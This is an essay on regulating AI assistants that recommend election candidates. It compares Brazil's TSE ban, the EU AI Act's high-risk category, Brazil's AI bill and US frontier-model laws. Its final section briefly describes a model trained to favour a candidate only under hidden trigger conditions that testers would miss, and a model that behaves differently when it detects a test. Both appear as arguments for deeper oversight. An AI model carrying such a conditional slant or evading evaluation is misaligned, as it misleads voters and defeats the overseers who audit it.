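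Justice Dias Toffoli told a seminar in the Dominican Republic in July that Brazilian law had delegated the adjustment of technological rules to the electoral court, which allowed it to respond faster than the ordinary legislative process could (TSE, 2026). He is right that the court is faster. But legislatures are slow partly because their members disagree about what the rules should be, and the TSE saved time by not having to settle such disagreements in public. It added the most far-reaching words in the ban, about answers that users request, after the consultation had closed.

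The bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, seems to want something like the court's flexibility. He told a conference on 11 November that traditional legislation cannot keep up with technology, and called for mechanisms that allow frequent updates (Borges, 2026, *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*). If Congress agrees, the general law will also leave much of the detail to regulators.

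An election authority also has a firm deadline, whereas a health regulator can put off a difficult rule for a year. The TSE could not postpone the 4 October vote. The deadline helped less than it might have, because the court's president did not specify what a compliance plan should contain until almost five months after the ban began.

Supporters can also argue that a specialised body understands the harm. The TSE has spent decades deciding what gives a candidate an unfair advantage, and no AI agency could match that experience, but most of it concerns published material. In June 2026, three months after the ban, Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques told an event in Brasília that the main concern was generative AI that can simulate real people in images, video and audio. Coutinho (2026), in *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético*, also quotes his prediction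 that some application would challenge electoral law and that the court would have to learn to deal with it. He was probably right. Judges who can recognise an unfair advantage may still not know how a language model produces one.

### Many regulators and one assistant

A voter might ask an assistant, "Which candidate would keep my diabetes medicine free?" A health regulator might want the assistant to explain the current benefit and how to claim it, while the TSE wants it to avoid favouring any candidate. A good answer can satisfy both by describing the benefit and listing what each candidate has promised. But if a provider uses a separate filter for each sector, one of them may block the whole answer.

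Conflicts between rules multiply across countries. If ten sector regulators in each of 50 countries wrote their own output rules, a provider would have 500 sets of rules to check after every update. Many would overlap, and companies already adapt products to local law, so compliance would be expensive rather than impossible. Large providers could bear the expense more easily than small ones. A general AI law could reduce the number of authorities within a country, but it would not reduce the differences between countries.

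Few sector regulators have the staff to examine a language model. Pontalti and colleagues recommend strengthening the TSE's institutional capacity and requiring annual independent audits of the largest platforms. The 2026 rules allow audits but don't require them every year. Hiring specialists at every regulator would be wasteful. A single public testing unit could serve all of them, with the TSE deciding what counts as favouritism and the unit measuring how often it happens.

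An election authority's attention also lapses between elections. Brazil's next regular elections are municipal ones in 2028, and providers will replace their models several times before then. TSE justices serve at most two consecutive two-year terms, so several of those who supervised the 2026 plans will have left. The ban remains in force, and ITS Rio's daily archive could show whether assistants are getting worse, but someone at the court has to check it in a year with no campaign. An annual test would cost little and solve much of this problem.

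A more serious objection is that the TSE judges elections and also controls speech about them. A voter may reasonably ask an assistant whether the court treated a candidate fairly, and the court has an interest in the answer. The recommendation ban does not cover criticism of the TSE, but the court wrote the ban and can extend it. Toffoli also told the seminar that Brazilian judges can act to remove fraudulent content without waiting for a complaint.

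Defenders can reply that somebody has to oversee an election, and that the alternatives may be worse. In India, a ministry in the prime minister's government instructed companies about bias in their models weeks before an election in which he was standing. A court is at least somewhat independent of the candidates and has to give reasons. That is a good reason to prefer a court to a ministry, but it doesn't justify having the same seven people write the rule, approve the compliance plans and judge the cases. Congress could let the TSE keep judging cases and have another agency supervise providers.

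### The EU's high-risk category for elections

The EU's general law, the AI Act, classes certain uses of AI as high-risk based on the system's purpose. These uses remain lawful, but the provider has to manage the risks, keep records and meet standards of accuracy. One high-risk category covers systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics.

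ChatGPT could fall into this category even though OpenAI does not sell it as a way to influence elections, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret a system's purpose broadly. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that providers may find it hard to escape.

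The draft describes how an assistant can stay outside the category in the case of elections, and *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), quotes its examples. A chatbot is outside if it clearly tells users that it cannot give voting advice, or if it provides only neutral facts, such as how to register and where to find a party's website. A tool that asks voters about their views and names the closest party is inside. A general assistant without safeguards can apparently count as such a tool, but EPD complains that the draft doesn't state this prominently and leaves it unclear how far it applies. EPD also wants the Commission to specify which safeguards are sufficient. An assistant that declines 97 out of 100 requests for voting advice could be inside or outside the category.

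European providers therefore have much the same incentive to refuse as Brazilian ones. But a provider in Europe may match voters with parties if it accepts the duties that come with a high-risk system, while in Brazil the match is unlawful however thoroughly the system is tested. The EU's approach is better for voters who want advice, provided that the duties improve that advice.

Van der Burgt, speaking for the Dutch data protection authority, told Euronews (2025) that chatbots should refuse to give voting advice, as they already do with certain questions about mental health and improvised weapons. The comparison with weapons is strained, because the Dutch have used online voting tools for years, and the authority used two of them, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, as the standard for its tests. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that one chatbot put the PVV or GroenLinks–PvdA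 first in more than 80% of cases. Although this is a strong reason to distrust that chatbot's advice, it gives less support for forbidding advice from one that matches voters accurately.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved the date to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces the change to a Commission proposal of November 2025, so legislators can also amend a general law fairly quickly, at least to postpone its duties. France will elect a president in April 2027, before the duties begin.

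EPD expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026. They will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. Each provider will decide for itself whether its assistant is high-risk, though the authorities that enforce the act will supervise that decision.

### One biased answer under different laws

Brazil's bill would also sort AI systems by risk. In the Senate's version, the data protection agency, ANPD, coordinates sector regulators, which keep responsibility for their own fields. Passing the bill would therefore not necessarily end the TSE's role, and it could give the court a technical partner. The Chamber may still change the text.

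American states have taken a different approach with laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than US$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve something like help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack by the model or a loss of control over it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on severe harm.

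Now suppose an assistant tells one voter that a particular candidate is the best choice.

| Law | Effect on the one answer | Effect on a consistent slant | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSE's recommendation ban | It breaks the ban, and a campaign or prosecutor can complain | The ban covers it, if someone can prove it | In force |
| EU AI Act, election category | No direct penalty; it may be evidence of weak safeguards | The provider may have to test for it and correct it, if the assistant is high-risk | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
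| PL 2338/2023, Senate version | Probably none | Depends on how regulators classify the assistant | Still before the Chamber |
| California and New York frontier laws | None | None, unless it contributes to a catastrophe | California's in force; New York's starts on 1 January 2027 |

The TSE's ban is the only one of these laws that directly prohibits an AI assistant from recommending a candidate. It is therefore the most useful to a candidate who loses votes to such recommendations, and the most intrusive for a voter who asked for one. The frontier laws would not apply even if ten million people received the same recommendation. This is not a flaw, because legislators wrote them to prevent a different kind of harm.

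### What other regulators could copy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against a general-purpose assistant three years before the TSE did. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using personal data on a large scale to train its models, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing kept young children from using it. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

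The service returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had added clearer notices, an age check, and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. People could also ask OpenAI to delete false information about themselves, but the company told the Garante that correcting it was technically impossible at the time.

The Garante got results within a month without an AI law, because OpenAI had lost a national market. It achieved least on what ChatGPT said about people, the issue most like the TSE's ban. It got further on training, because training uses personal data and data protection law covers any company's use of it. Few other sector regulators have a mandate that covers so much of how a model is made.

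Financial regulators are already familiar with the TSE's problem of separating information from recommendations. In the EU and Britain, a firm generally needs authorisation to give a client a personal recommendation about investments, but not to publish general information. A financial regulator could copy the court's power to demand data and the use of paired tests. It could send an assistant the same question about two funds, changing only the name, and compare the answers. It would also have the advantage over the TSE of supervising its sector all year.

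A ban on recommendations suits medicine less well than elections. A voter who gets no advice from an assistant can read a newspaper, but someone with chest pain who gets no advice may wait too long to call an ambulance. A medical regulator should care more about accuracy, which is easier to test than neutrality because many medical questions have a right answer. Medical-device law would face the same difficulty as Europe's election category. It usually depends on what the maker intends a product to do, and the maker of a general assistant can deny that it intended a diagnosis.

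Both kinds of regulator might do better to start with the institutions they already license. A central bank can tell banks not to offer customers an assistant until they have tested it, and the banks will then demand evidence from the provider. The TSE cannot do the same, because voters can use ChatGPT without going through a licensed institution.

Compliance plans could work in any of these sectors, as long as the regulator chooses the measures of success. The Brazilian plans would have been more useful if the regulator had required each provider to report the same figure, such as how often its assistant recommended a candidate in a fixed set of conversations.

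### Answers and the model behind them

The TSE regulates assistants, not the frontier models they run on. A provider can satisfy the court by adding a filter or changing the system instructions, without changing the model. The court could check every answer about Lula without learning whether the model's weights could be stolen, whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test.

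The EU AI Act puts duties on makers of general-purpose models as well as on high-risk uses. A voluntary code of practice explains how makers can meet those duties, and for the most advanced models it covers security and risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Of the four companies whose chatbots the Dutch authority tested, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the whole code and xAI has signed parts of it, according to Firstpost's *Don’t let AI chatbots tell you how to vote*. The code also lists harmful manipulation as a serious risk, so a model that was very good at covertly influencing how people vote could concern the EU's AI Office as well as an election authority.

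Overseeing training matters for elections too. Someone inside a company could train a model to favour a candidate only under certain conditions, such as when a user in a closely contested state asks about crime during the last week of the campaign. Testers could send thousands of questions without meeting those conditions. To find such a slant, an examiner would need access to the training data, records of who had changed it, and the model itself. Article 96 gives a judge neither the time nor the experts for this. An agency that supervised developers throughout the year could do the work before the campaign and give the TSE its findings.
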